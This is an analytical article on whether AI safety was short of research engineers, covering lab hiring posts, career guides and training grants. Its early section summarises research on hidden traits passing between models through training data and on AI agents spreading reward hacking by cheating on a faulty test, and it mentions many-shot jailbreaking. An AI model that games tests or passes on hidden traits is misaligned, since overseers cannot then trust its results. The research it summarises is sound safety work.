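# The claim that research engineers are the bottleneck for AI safety, and its effect on training programs

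## What research engineers do, and what it means to call them a bottleneck

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including harm their builders did not intend. From late 2021, AI laboratories told people who wanted to join the field that skilled engineers were in short supply, and some said engineers were what they lacked most. Career advisers and funders repeated this, and from 2022 a series of training programs opened in which newcomers spent much of their time writing code. Judging whether the claim was right requires being clear about what an engineer contributes to a safety project and what it means to call one kind of worker the bottleneck.

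A research engineer builds and runs the software and experiments that machine-learning research needs, while a research lead chooses the questions, designs the research program and supervises others. Engineers matter most in empirical safety research, which relies on experiments with existing AI models. The mathematical and conceptual branches of the field need far less code.

### One experiment, step by step

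In a puzzle called subliminal learning, researchers tell one language model, the "teacher", to act as though it loves cats, and it then writes sequences of numbers. A second model, the "student", trains on those numbers alone. In some cases the student then names the cat as its favorite animal much more often than before, although its training data contains no reference to cats. This is a safety concern because developers often train models on the output of other models, and could pass on a trait without seeing it in the data.

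In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) investigated when the effect occurs. They had the teacher continue number sequences until they had 10,000 valid examples, discarding any output that contained anything other than three-digit numbers and separators. They trained the student on these examples, then asked it 50 questions, 100 times each, and counted how many of the 5,000 answers contained the animal's name. They usually repeated the procedure with six random seeds so that the result would not depend on one lucky batch of numbers.

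One setting in the training step greatly affected the result. The experimenters trained the student with a common shortcut called LoRA, which freezes each table W₀ of the student's weights (the numbers that fix its behavior) and learns a small correction to it: W = W₀ + (α/r)BA. Here B and A are two thin tables of numbers, α scales the correction, and r, the "rank", is the width of the thin tables, which limits how complicated the correction can be. With the wolf as the favored animal, the student named a wolf in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32, and only 10.3% at rank 512. The researchers who discovered the effect had used rank 8 for models of this kind and had seen it for only four animals. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights without LoRA, the effect disappeared.

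Testing ten ranks with six seeds each means training sixty students and collecting 300,000 answers, for one animal and one wording of the instructions. The engineering work is writing code that generates text fast enough, filters out bad lines, trains sixty models without mixing up their settings, and detects runs that failed silently. Suspecting that rank might explain the effect, and deciding which comparison would settle it, is research direction. The two are hard to separate, though, because someone who treated rank as a technical default and left it at 8 would have missed most of what there was to find.

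Other experiments involve little or no training but run at a much larger scale. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another, using 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. One experiment needed 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent worked on a programming problem over five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbors. The idea is simple, but the software has to deliver the right neighbors' code to more than 3,000 agents in every round, run each submission against a set of tests that includes a deliberately faulty one, and record which agents cheated.

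### Why language models raised the need for engineering

Experiments on large language models became a serious part of AI safety after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Jones (2021), who worked at Anthropic, an AI company founded with a focus on safety, explained why in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. GPT-3 might already have some of the faults that people feared in future systems, so researchers could look for them and test remedies, whereas before they could mostly only make predictions. But experimenting on such a model required custom software, which Jones put at hundreds of thousands to millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had learned to handle code on that scale.

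Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the models. A large model does not fit on a single GPU, the type of processor that runs these systems, so engineers have to split it across several and keep the parts synchronized. Researchers who study the inner workings of models ran into the same problem. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability* reports that the mathematics of one of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder, is fairly simple, and that the hard part was spreading it over many GPUs once the models no longer fit on one. BlueDot's *I'm an experienced SWE*, a guide for graduates of an AI safety course, describes the engineer's contribution as taking an experiment that works on 1,000 examples and running it efficiently on millions.

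Many experiments start smaller than that. Hughes and Perez mention in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* that about 50 lines of code were enough for a first test of "many-shot jailbreaking", a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Perez, an experienced safety researcher, does about 75% of his work in this quick mode. He and Hughes recommend moving to reviewed, tested and maintainable code once an idea has shown promise and the project needs more computing power or more people. A 50-line script can be that short because it sends its questions to a model that other engineers already keep running, so the two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Still, not every safety experiment requires as many lines of code as Jones describes.

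### Four skills and the job titles that go with them

The most useful breakdown of the work comes from Gleave (2020), in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, a guide that Adam Gleave wrote as a doctoral student at Berkeley who had interviewed prospective research engineers. Gleave distinguishes four skill sets:

- software engineering, such as infrastructure and the simulated environments in which AI systems act;
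- machine-learning implementation, which means turning a research idea into a working model;
- research direction, which means having good ideas and designing experiments;
- theory, which means building good abstractions and reasoning mathematically.

A research engineer, in this scheme, has a lot of implementation skill and some software engineering. Researchers in deep learning, the branch of AI that produced today's language models, need both implementation and research direction, in proportions that vary. In most other branches of machine learning, researchers live mainly by research direction with some theory, and theorists mainly by theory. Gleave calls the mapping approximate. (On who was scarcer, Gleave's answer was that the field lacked both experienced researchers and research engineers.)

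A strong software engineer can usually learn implementation, although the different style of work takes some getting used to. Research direction and theory tend to take much longer to learn, and people learn them by working with experienced researchers in a doctoral program or an industrial lab.

Job titles are a poor guide to who does which work. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) distinguishes research leads, who add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, from "research contributors", who add it mainly by carrying projects out quickly. Google DeepMind marks roughly that difference with the titles Research Scientist and Research Engineer, though people with either title can lead a project. OpenAI and Anthropic call everyone a Member of Technical Staff, and Jones wrote that Anthropic drew no hard line between researchers and engineers. So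 when a laboratory says it lacks engineers, it may want people who can also design experiments, and counting vacancies by title will not show whether it does.

A newcomer's work also depends on the supervisor. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) weighs execution more heavily than direction when judging junior collaborators, because Perez usually sets the direction on those projects. By that standard, a junior collaborator is doing really well if they discuss an idea one day and report the next day whether it worked.

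### What a bottleneck is

*Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, published in 2018 by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, defines a bottleneck as "the resource that a field most needs in order to make progress". Economists would describe it as the input with the highest marginal value, meaning that one more unit of it would add more to output than one more unit of anything else, given how much of each there already is.

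Suppose a team has 12 experiments worth running each month, 4 engineers who each run 2 a month, and 2 leads who can each supervise 5 engineers. Its monthly output is the smallest of three numbers: the experiments worth running (12), twice the number of engineers (8), and ten times the number of leads (20, because each lead can supervise five engineers running two experiments each). The team therefore runs 8 experiments a month.

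| Experiments worth running | Engineers | Experiments run | What one more engineer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 12 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| 30 | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

At the start, engineers are the bottleneck. A fifth and a sixth engineer would each add two experiments a month, while a third lead or a thirteenth idea would add none. A seventh engineer would also add none, because the team would have run out of experiments worth running. Suppose a new AI model then raises so many questions that 30 experiments a month are worth running. Engineers are the bottleneck again until the team has ten of them. Nobody is free to supervise an eleventh, so only another lead would then help. Supervision does run short in practice. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (80,000 Hours, 2026) describes research management as a substantial bottleneck.

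"We are bottlenecked on engineers" can therefore be true when the team writes its job advertisement and false a year later, after two good hires. Better tools have the same effect as hiring. If coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code with little human help, let each of the original four engineers run three experiments instead of two, the team reaches 12 experiments with no new staff. 80,000 Hours warned in 2018 that bottlenecks can change rapidly. It also noted that organizations tend to describe their needs over the next year or so, while a person investing in new skills is planning for roughly 5 to 20 years.

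Real teams divide work less strictly than this one. Leads write code and engineers have ideas, so several kinds of hires can be worth making, and the difference in their value may be small. If a lead costs three times as much to find and employ as an engineer, the most valuable next hire may not be the best use of the next dollar.

### Vacancies, rejected applicants and the needs of the field

An open vacancy is weak evidence of a bottleneck. The hypothetical team with seven engineers and 12 ideas might well have money for three more engineers and advertise for them, but filling those posts would not produce any more experiments. A vacancy may also stay open only because the salary is too low, which is one reason economists have long been wary of the word "shortage". *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* (Alchian, Arrow and Capron, 1958) examined in what sense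 a shortage of engineers can exist. Raising pay can be expensive, however. 80,000 Hours calculated that an employer with ten equally paid staff who raises everyone's salary by 10% to attract one more person in effect pays about double for that person.

A large number of rejected applicants is equally weak evidence that no bottleneck exists. Employers typically accept between 1% and 10% of applicants, by the same organization's estimate, so even one three times keener than usual to hire would turn most people away. Small differences between candidates can also matter a lot once an employer subtracts the cost of salary and managers' time. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* illustrates this with made-up figures. Three possible hires produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, and each takes up $100,000 of a manager's time, so their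 net contributions are $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces 36% more than the next but contributes five times as much on net, so the same employer can be desperate to hire the best and indifferent to the other two. AI safety seems to be in a similar position today. Many research fellowships admit fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), yet senior researchers who could mentor newcomers remain hard to find.

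An employer that calls research engineers a bottleneck is describing what would help it with its current projects and managers, which may not be what would most help the field. The field can also benefit from people who start new teams, because they bring new ideas and supervision, but existing employers don't advertise for them. Hiring can also solve one employer's problem without helping the field, as when a laboratory recruits an engineer from another safety team. In interviews at the end of 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, found that technical employers mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on established lines of research, while the field as a whole might gain more from people who set new ones.

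### Two versions of the claim

The claim that AI safety is short of engineers has had two meanings. The strong version is that engineers were scarcer than researchers, leads, money or any other input to AI safety work. The weaker version is that very good engineers were valuable and hard to hire, as were people in other roles.

Only a comparison can support the strong claim. The claim would gain support if employers with worthwhile experiments waiting, and leads with time to spare, chose a good engineer over an equally good researcher or lead, or if teams got more done after adding only engineers. It would lose support if employers said they would rather have another lead, if newly hired engineers had to wait for a project or a supervisor, or if engineers who could do the job well couldn't find one while the money to pay them went unspent.

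The weaker claim needs less evidence. Long searches, high pay and a reluctance to lose recent hires all support it. Posts that fill quickly from a pool of equally strong candidates would be evidence against it. 80,000 Hours had seen this by 2018 with some positions, not specifically engineering ones, that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier.

Employers' estimates of what their staff are worth don't by themselves support the strong claim. In 2018 80,000 Hours asked organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, how much money would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. Many named hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some named millions. 80,000 Hours advised people not to rely on these figures when choosing a career. Most respondents seemed to have answered by gut feeling within a couple of minutes.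 Organizations that raise money easily will also name a high figure for almost anyone, and keeping an employee saves the cost of a new search. A million-dollar answer about an engineer would be consistent with either claim unless the same employer had also valued a lead.

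## What the laboratories said when they were hiring

On November 23, 2021, Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about advanced AI. "We are bottlenecked on aligned engineering talent," Jones wrote. "Specifically engineering talent." He said Anthropic would always like more researchers and operations staff, but a shortage of great engineers was what limited its safety work. He had spoken to several other safety organizations, which he didn't name, and said they felt the same.

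That is the strong claim, at least for Anthropic, and it was new. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million of funding that May, it said it was hiring researchers, engineers and operational experts, and did not give any of them priority.

### Jones's argument

Jones wrote that GPT-3 had brought experiments into safety research, and that few people in the field could write the custom software these experiments needed. He concluded that engineering limited the work. But he called it only plausible that studying GPT-3 would help with later systems, and wrote that experiments should never be the whole of the field.

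The premises explain why demand for engineers rose quickly while the field had few of them, but they don't establish the conclusion. Engineers are the bottleneck only if the field doesn't first run out of good experiments or people to supervise them. Jones didn't say how many experiments were waiting at Anthropic. Money probably wasn't the constraint there, since the company raised another $580 million in April 2022, partly to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure".

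Anthropic could also hire from outside AI safety. According to Jones, every engineer at the company had been a great software engineer before joining the field. The relevant supply was therefore software engineers who might be willing to move, and many of them had presumably never heard that they were wanted.

The post's second argument is about status. Jones thought many engineers were put off by the idea that laboratory researchers invent the fun prototypes and leave engineers to clean them up, so they applied for research positions, where employers judged them on their weaker skills. Jones replied that the prototypes now required serious engineering, and offered some anecdotes. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors are engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers had spent weeks studying learning curves, the graphs that track a model's progress in training, while one of its purest researchers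 had spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs on different machines use to call one another. The new hire who had most excited the staff was an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

These stories make a good case that engineers matter, but they make it harder to rank engineers above researchers, because whoever fills Anthropic's engineering vacancy will evidently do some research too. They also suggest that part of the shortage came from good engineers applying for the wrong job.

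### The test for applicants

Jones encouraged people to apply if a few weeks would be enough for them to add a feature to one of the main machine-learning libraries, or to repair a serious bug there. These libraries are shared code, such as PyTorch, that others use to build models. People who could reach that level with a month or two of effort should apply too. He liked this test because it was close to what his colleagues did all day. In a message to a mailing list for women in machine learning, *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* (2021), he wrote that such changes were "what all our research reduces to". When he met possible applicants in person, he also asked for their thoughts on AI and the future, and hoped for a nuanced answer.

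The only firm requirements were to be a great software engineer and easy to get on with. It also helped to have experience with distributed systems (software that runs across many machines at once) or numerical computing, to be able to read current research papers, or to have a rarer specialty such as security. Several of Anthropic's staff had just one of these extras, or none. Machine learning wasn't the main hurdle either. Jones told one developer who knew almost none of it that a few months of full-time study would probably be enough, given some calculus, linear algebra and probability.

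Anthropic's standard was very high for software engineering and fairly low for machine learning. Training a newcomer to meet it would mostly mean producing an excellent software engineer, which a short course can't do. Jones had planned a companion piece on how to reach the standard, but found the subject much harder than he expected and referred readers to a software engineering guide by 80,000 Hours. One reader with more than five years' experience said the guide seemed to be for people with none, and asked how an average engineer becomes the kind Anthropic wanted.

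### Objections from readers

Some readers doubted that there was a shortage. One had been to effective altruism meetups in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area, where most people seemed to be software engineers. Jones gave three reasons why Anthropic could still be short of them. Engineers didn't know they were wanted, which the post was meant to fix. They had the wrong skills, and more often lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems than with machine learning. And Anthropic was looking for "very, very good software engineers".

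That answer narrows the claim a good deal, because a field can have plenty of engineers and still have too few who are good enough for one demanding employer. The first reason is different in kind from the other two. If awareness was the problem, a widely read blog post could solve much of it, and there would be little need to train anyone.

Another reader complained that "great" was too vague, and that there are more ways to be a great engineer than writing changes to a machine-learning library. Jones said he had left the word broad on purpose. He and several other engineers in AI safety had made serious efforts to define great software engineering, and each time felt they had captured details but missed the whole. They wanted a level of tacit skill, and the library test was the best description they had found. This is believable, but it makes the shortage hard to check from outside, because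 an employer that can't define the skill can't easily count the people who have it.

The word "aligned" also drew a question about why the engineers had to share Anthropic's concerns, when the company seemed likely to attract talented people who didn't. Jones had listed caring about AI safety as optional, yet his headline claim was about aligned engineers. The difference matters because only a tiny part of the huge software industry worried about advanced AI in 2021. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory in Berkeley, was looking beyond that group at the time. It thought almost all the talent was outside effective altruism, and it wanted to pay competitive salaries so that it could fill suitable roles from there.

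Some of the comments came from people the field had turned away. One had received a rejection from Anthropic for a researcher position five minutes earlier, and joked that the post explained it. A self-taught programmer who had spent four years looking for a way into machine learning or AI safety described the message as an emergency that only a 99th-percentile programmer living in the right place could help with. Such rejections are compatible with a shortage of exceptional engineers, but they count against the looser claim that anyone who can code is badly needed.

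Location ruled out others, including a would-be applicant in Ukraine and an experienced engineer who was raising a child and could only work remotely and part-time. Anthropic wanted its staff in San Francisco for at least a quarter of each month. Jones conceded that this "certainly loses us some talent" but said the company had so far found the loss worth accepting for the sake of its culture. A remote engineer might have contributed much less. Still, Anthropic was turning away some of the people it said it lacked most, so it did not put hiring another engineer above every other concern.

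### What other employers asked for

Jones's remark that other organizations felt the same can be checked against what they published. Staff at Redwood, which was on his list of places to apply, took questions from the public in early October 2021, about seven weeks before his post. Asked about their biggest bottlenecks over the next five years, they expected trouble hiring people who were good at some combination of leading machine-learning projects, carrying them out and choosing which problems to work on. They also worried that underdeveloped theory would leave too little compelling applied research to do, and that the organization would become harder to coordinate as it grew. The hiring problem they described is closer to a shortage of research leads than of engineers, and the lack of applied research is a shortage of experiments worth running. But Redwood did not think its projects depended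 much on having the top machine-learning researchers, which fits Jones's view better.

Six days after Jones's post, *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles* (Jack R and billzito, 2021) listed five vacancies in order of how much Redwood wanted more applications for each. A generalist to help run Redwood and its shared office space came first. Research and engineering staff came second, on a single line, ahead of two office managers and a sous chef. The next spring, before mentioning technical roles, *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles (Operations and Technical)* named the four roles that Redwood was most excited to fill: an operations manager, a head of community, an IT analyst and someone to lead recruiting and its coding bootcamp.

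A list like this ranks the applications an employer wants more of, which isn't quite the same as ranking the people it needs. Redwood had just had 500 applicants for its bootcamp, so it may have been better supplied with technical candidates than with office managers. Even so, none of these statements clearly describes a laboratory limited above all by engineers.

In the autumn of 2020, a year before Jones used the word, OpenAI's team for aligning GPT-3 announced that it had the problems, the money and a research plan, but was "bottlenecked" by excellent researchers and engineers. The team had seven members and planned to hire one or two more over the following months. It may have really needed them, but "bottlenecked" sounds like a much larger shortage.

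OpenAI's later statements are milder. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) invited both research engineers and research scientists to apply. The only gap it singled out was in robustness and interpretability, where the company thought it was investing too little, and it asked for scientists to fill that gap. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which launched a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, called for "excellent ML researchers and engineers" without ranking them.

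Jan Leike, who co-led that team, told 80,000 Hours in August 2023 that it had about 20 people and expected to add at least 10 engineers, scientists and managers by the end of the year. He made no strong distinction between engineers and scientists, since everyone had to write code and run experiments, and said that good ideas would not be enough without people to build and test them. But other people at OpenAI had already built the software for running large language models, so the team's members only had to be comfortable using and debugging it.

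In the spring of 2022, DeepMind's two safety teams advertised for research scientists and research engineers. One of the teams also advertised for software engineers and cognitive scientists. The teams were open to people with any balance of research and software skills. As a rough guide, anyone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours, and who shared the teams' interests, would probably get an interview for a research engineering job. Many of the projects open to engineers on the Alignment team used smaller models, which were less of an engineering challenge. A year later, when DeepMind advertised for a safety research engineer, it asked for the ability to write code in at least one programming language and listed experience with machine-learning libraries and distributed computing as nice to have.

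An employee of Cohere, a company that sells language models, also replied to Jones, commenting in a personal capacity that technical people of this kind were "one of our major bottlenecks" in building up the company's safety team. Ought, which was developing an AI research assistant called Elicit, responded to Jones with its own version of the message in November 2022. It said AI safety needed not only great engineers but also great product builders, meaning designers, product managers and web developers, and it was hiring for those roles.

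The table classifies these statements by what each employer claimed about engineers. "Neither" means the employer advertised for engineers or other staff without saying that good engineers were especially scarce or valuable.

| Date | Employer | Whom it wanted | Claim about engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2020 | OpenAI | Excellent researchers and engineers | Weaker |
| May 2021 | Anthropic | Researchers, engineers and operational experts | Neither |
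| October 2021 | Redwood | People who can lead, carry out and choose research | Neither |
| November 2021 | Anthropic, in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* | Great engineers, ahead of researchers | Strong |
| November 2021 | Redwood, through Jack R and billzito | A generalist, then research and engineering staff | Neither |
| Late 2021 or after | Cohere employee | Technical staff, as one of several bottlenecks | Weaker |
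| Spring 2022 | Redwood | Mainly operations staff | Neither |
| Spring 2022 | DeepMind | Scientists and engineers of several kinds | Neither |
| August 2022 | OpenAI | Research engineers and research scientists | Neither |
| November 2022 | Ought | Product builders | Neither |
| June 2023 | DeepMind | A research engineer | Neither |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Researchers and engineers | Neither |
| August 2023 | OpenAI, in the 80,000 Hours interview | Engineers, scientists and managers | Weaker |

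Only Jones made the strong claim. Even he put it more mildly in February 2022, when he told readers looking for work in the United States that Anthropic was hiring, "especially for great engineers".

### How far to trust a recruiting post

An employer knows better than anyone which of its jobs are unfilled and what its staff are waiting for, so Jones's account of Anthropic carries some weight. But he was also recruiting, and he told the mailing list that the post was a "long-form pitch for the role". The pitch could still be sincere, but he had every reason to stress the need, risked nothing by doing so, and had no reason to look for evidence against it.

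Ranking engineers above researchers, however, could put off researchers, whom Anthropic also wanted. Most employers in the table avoided such a ranking, so Jones's decision to make one is some evidence that he meant it. But he was also trying to steer engineers away from research vacancies and toward engineering ones, which makes the evidence weaker.

Anthropic was also unusual. It was less than a year old and building its software for large models from scratch, while Leike's team at OpenAI could use what colleagues had already built. A new laboratory like this might well need engineers before anything else, and might need them less urgently once that software was built. With around 40 staff in April 2022, Anthropic was large for the time. In October 2021, Redwood guessed very roughly that about 100 people in the world worked on alignment out of concern for catastrophic risk. In a field that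 small, one fast-growing employer's vacancies could easily be mistaken for the needs of the whole field.

Jones also didn't say how many engineering posts were open, how long they stayed open, how many candidates turned Anthropic down, or what it paid. Even those figures would support only the weaker claim, because none of them compares engineers with researchers or leads.

The post also dates from a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI and its risks to a much wider public. The field grew quickly around that time. In August 2023, Leike recalled that perhaps three to five people at OpenAI had worked on training models with human feedback two years earlier. He estimated that probably more than 100 people at the company now worked on alignment, if human feedback work was included. A single team's needs can also change. In 2026 Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind,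 told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his team's bottleneck had moved from working out the ideal approach to getting obviously useful measures adopted in a complicated organization.

Readers in 2021 had little reason to make such allowances. One commenter with a software background had been torn between becoming a research scientist and a research engineer, having read in an older document that the field was short of both. After reading Jones, they concluded that engineers were now scarcer and leaned toward engineering, which also seemed easier to get into.

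## How career advisers and funders passed the claim on

Career advisers had been encouraging people to become research engineers for three years before Jones's post. In November 2018, 80,000 Hours released a podcast interview with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on OpenAI's safety team, and Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) presented Ziegler's career as a shortcut others might copy. He had dropped out of a machine learning doctorate at Stanford that might have taken six years, prepared for six weeks, and got the job at OpenAI.

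Olsson's 80,000 Hours guide, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), described the route. Ziegler had asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to study. Ziegler and a housemate read 20 to 30 papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. They wrote their own versions of a handful of the algorithms, spending two to ten days on each, and kept working on one until it nearly matched OpenAI's version.

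Before those six weeks, though, Ziegler already had a computer science degree from MIT and strong programming skills. Olsson said her guide was for people who could pass a Google software engineering interview, and she expected them to need at least 200 hours to learn to build and debug machine-learning systems. Ziegler and Olsson both believed other people could repeat what he did, but his success alone can't show how many of those who tried would fail.

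Olsson wrote that some safety teams wanted a growing number of engineers, and she listed vacancies at OpenAI, DeepMind and several smaller organizations. She thought engineering jobs on safety teams were probably less competitive than similar ones elsewhere in the AI industry. This gives some support to the weaker claim that good engineers were hard to hire, but she did not say whether researchers were harder to find.

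### Gleave's comparison

In his 2020 career guide, Adam Gleave wrote that progress was bottlenecked on both experienced researchers and research engineers. He said most of the industry groups he had spoken to slightly preferred additional researchers, but this depended heavily on the person, since the same groups would rather hire a great engineer than an average researcher.

This is the kind of evidence needed to support the strong claim, but it points mildly against it. It is also limited, because Gleave didn't name the groups or say how many there were. He was writing before Anthropic existed, when safety experiments on large language models had barely begun. Engineers could have become the scarcer of the two by late 2021, but Jones's post was mostly about Anthropic, so it isn't enough to show whether they had.

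### From "the bottleneck" to "a key bottleneck"

About three months after Jones's post, 80,000 Hours published a new review of software engineering as a career. The reviewer argued that an experiment on a very large model can cost millions of dollars, so even a small gain in efficiency is worth a lot. Experts had told the reviewer they expected this work to remain "a key bottleneck in AI safety research for many years".

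The advisers had already softened Jones's claim by calling research engineers a key bottleneck, which allows for others. Their summary also described both engineers and operations staff as groups that organizations needed and struggled to hire.

Many people at organizations the reviewer had spoken to said they struggled to hire extremely talented software engineers. Some organizations on the review's list were AI laboratories, but others had nothing to do with AI, such as Wave, which provides financial services in developing countries, and Our World in Data, which publishes statistics. These reports are good support for the weaker claim. They also suggest that some of the difficulty came from wanting excellent engineers who believed in the organization's mission, and such people are hard to find whether or not the organization works on AI.

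Pay may also have been part of the problem. A Google engineer who commented on the review estimated that leaving a top technology company for two years and then returning would cost about $2 million in lifetime earnings. The engineer based this figure on intuition rather than data, and according to the review, leading safety laboratories paid about as much as large technology firms. Still, if money was keeping senior engineers in their jobs, better offers would have helped the field more than courses.

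Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, published later in 2022, moved further from the strong claim. He told strong software engineers to consider applying for jobs immediately and referred them to Jones's post and the 80,000 Hours review. But he thought most people in the field agreed that anyone who could lead research with a good, novel agenda should do that instead. He recommended aiming for pure software engineering only to people who already had the skills, could gain them quickly, or might become world-class at it but at nothing else in the field.

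Rogers-Smith's practical advice still involved a lot of coding. He wrote that even future research leads needed to become decent machine-learning engineers, and that the early steps toward leading and contributing were much the same. The default way to become a lead was a doctorate, which takes years, but a newcomer who wanted to start right away could reimplement published papers or apply to Redwood's coding bootcamp. A reader could therefore agree that leads were more valuable and still spend the next six months programming. Another guide, *AGI safety career advice*, told people from physics and mathematics that coding skill was a much more important prerequisite than theory. Like Rogers-Smith's advice, this concerns what researchers need to be able to do and doesn't imply that engineers are scarcer than researchers.

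80,000 Hours reviewed technical safety research as a career in 2023 and judged that research lead roles probably had more impact than contributor roles, many of which are engineering jobs, but that a person's fit for the role mattered more. It also warned that jobs in the field could be very hard to get.

### How many independent sources there were

By 2023, the claim that AI safety needed engineers had appeared on half a dozen pages by different people. These writers had been reading and advising one another, so a newcomer could have mistaken the repeated claim for broad agreement.

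The February 2022 review from 80,000 Hours thanks 13 people for discussions and comments, without giving their employers. At least two of them were at Anthropic: Jones, who is listed first, and Nova DasSarma, who worked on computing infrastructure. To show how valuable an engineer can be, the review uses an example from Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's research on the inner workings of models. He had argued that Anthropic's systems researcher could easily make the company at least 10% more efficient. The "experienced engineers" the reviewer consulted recommended learning distributed systems, numerical systems or security, all of which Jones had listed as useful extras.

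The review also repeated Jones's test for applicants, but no longer required the bug they could fix in a machine-learning library to be serious. It said that someone who passed could probably apply directly to Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Jones had been describing whom Anthropic would want, and DeepMind's own test that spring was to reproduce a research paper.

In the same month, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's 2018 guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than when she wrote it, and gave Jones's post as an example. The post, the review and the updated guide now agreed, but the review and the guide both relied on the post.

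Rogers-Smith wrote that he had "straight-up copied stuff" from Gleave, Olsson, Rohin Shah and others, and he thanked Gleave and Jones for feedback. He also restored some of what the review had left out. Beside Jones's test, he noted that it described people Anthropic would hire immediately and expect to contribute in their first week, and that it couldn't show whether someone might become such a person.

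In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours in turn thanks Rogers-Smith for his help and his guide, and Gleave and Shah for reviewing it. The organization's older *AI safety researcher career review* gave his guide as its top recommendation for readers who already knew the field.

| Date | Advice | What it drew on | View of engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Olsson's guide | Ziegler's and other engineers' experience, open vacancies | Demand growing |
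| 2020 | Gleave's guide | Conversations with industry groups | Scarce, but researchers slightly more wanted |
| February 2022 | 80,000 Hours on software engineering | Jones, DasSarma, unnamed experts, several employers | A key bottleneck |
| 2022 | Rogers-Smith's guide | Gleave, Olsson, Shah, Jones and others | Good for strong engineers; leading is better for those who can |
| 2023 | 80,000 Hours on technical research | Rogers-Smith, Gleave, Shah and others | Leads probably higher in impact |

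For the years after GPT-3, the only original evidence is Jones's account of Anthropic and what the unnamed experts told 80,000 Hours, and some of those experts may have been Jones and his colleagues. Gleave's conversations are an older, separate source. The 2018 story also has some connection to Anthropic, because Ziegler followed the advice of Amodei, who later co-founded the company.

The evidence on the other side has the same problem. Gleave gave feedback on both of the later texts that favored research leads, so they do little to confirm his view that employers slightly preferred researchers.

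This doesn't make the advice wrong. Few people were running safety experiments on very large models in early 2022, and a careful adviser would have had to ask some of them. But it does mean that the number of pages repeating the message is weak evidence that it was true. None of the advisers, including those who talked to Jones, repeated his ranking of engineers above researchers.

### What newcomers read on a course

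The message also reached people through AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on AI safety. The 2022 program's session on careers assigned all participants an excerpt from Gleave's guide, including the passage on employers' slight preference for researchers over engineers.

They then chose two or three pieces from a list of eleven. An introduction to coding came first, Jones's post second, Olsson's guide third, and Rogers-Smith's guide sixth. The organizers suggested the earlier items for people with less programming or machine-learning experience and the later ones for people with more research experience. The later items included exercises in research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Beginners, who were the least able to meet Anthropic's standard soon, were therefore the most likely to read that it lacked engineers more than anything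 else.

The session ended with possible next steps, starting with steps such as a programming course, a coding bootcamp, a machine-learning course and replicating papers, followed by writing about alignment, research internships and doctorates. Participants were told to put building skills first when in doubt, even if that meant doing less useful work early in their careers. BlueDot Impact, which runs the course, later published Rogers-Smith's guide for its students with minor updates.

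### What funders paid for

The advisers also told readers where to find money. Olsson suggested that people apply for a grant if they needed to quit their jobs to study, and the February 2022 review named two funds that might pay software engineers to learn machine learning.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, funded organized training, including the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a bootcamp in machine-learning engineering. It first gave ARENA $18,800 in February 2023, then another £100,000. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture*, an entry in an online database of grants, lists a further $223,569 for Conjecture, the company that was to host the program. In July 2024, Open Philanthropy gave £245,895, according to its *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024).

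The largest grant by far came in January 2025. Open Philanthropy originally announced £817,200, but Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025), updated that May, gives an amended figure of £845,790, or about $1.04 million. The five grants total roughly $1.7 million.

Open Philanthropy's stated purpose for funding ARENA changed slightly. At first it was to help people interested in AI safety develop technical expertise in machine learning. From 2024 it was "upskilling in ML engineering" so that talented people could contribute directly to alignment in technical roles. Open Philanthropy evidently thought the field could use more people with these skills, but it did not say that engineers were scarcer than researchers or supervisors, or estimate how many jobs were available to ARENA's graduates. Its grant descriptions are only two or three sentences long, so the grantmakers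 may have had reasons they didn't publish.

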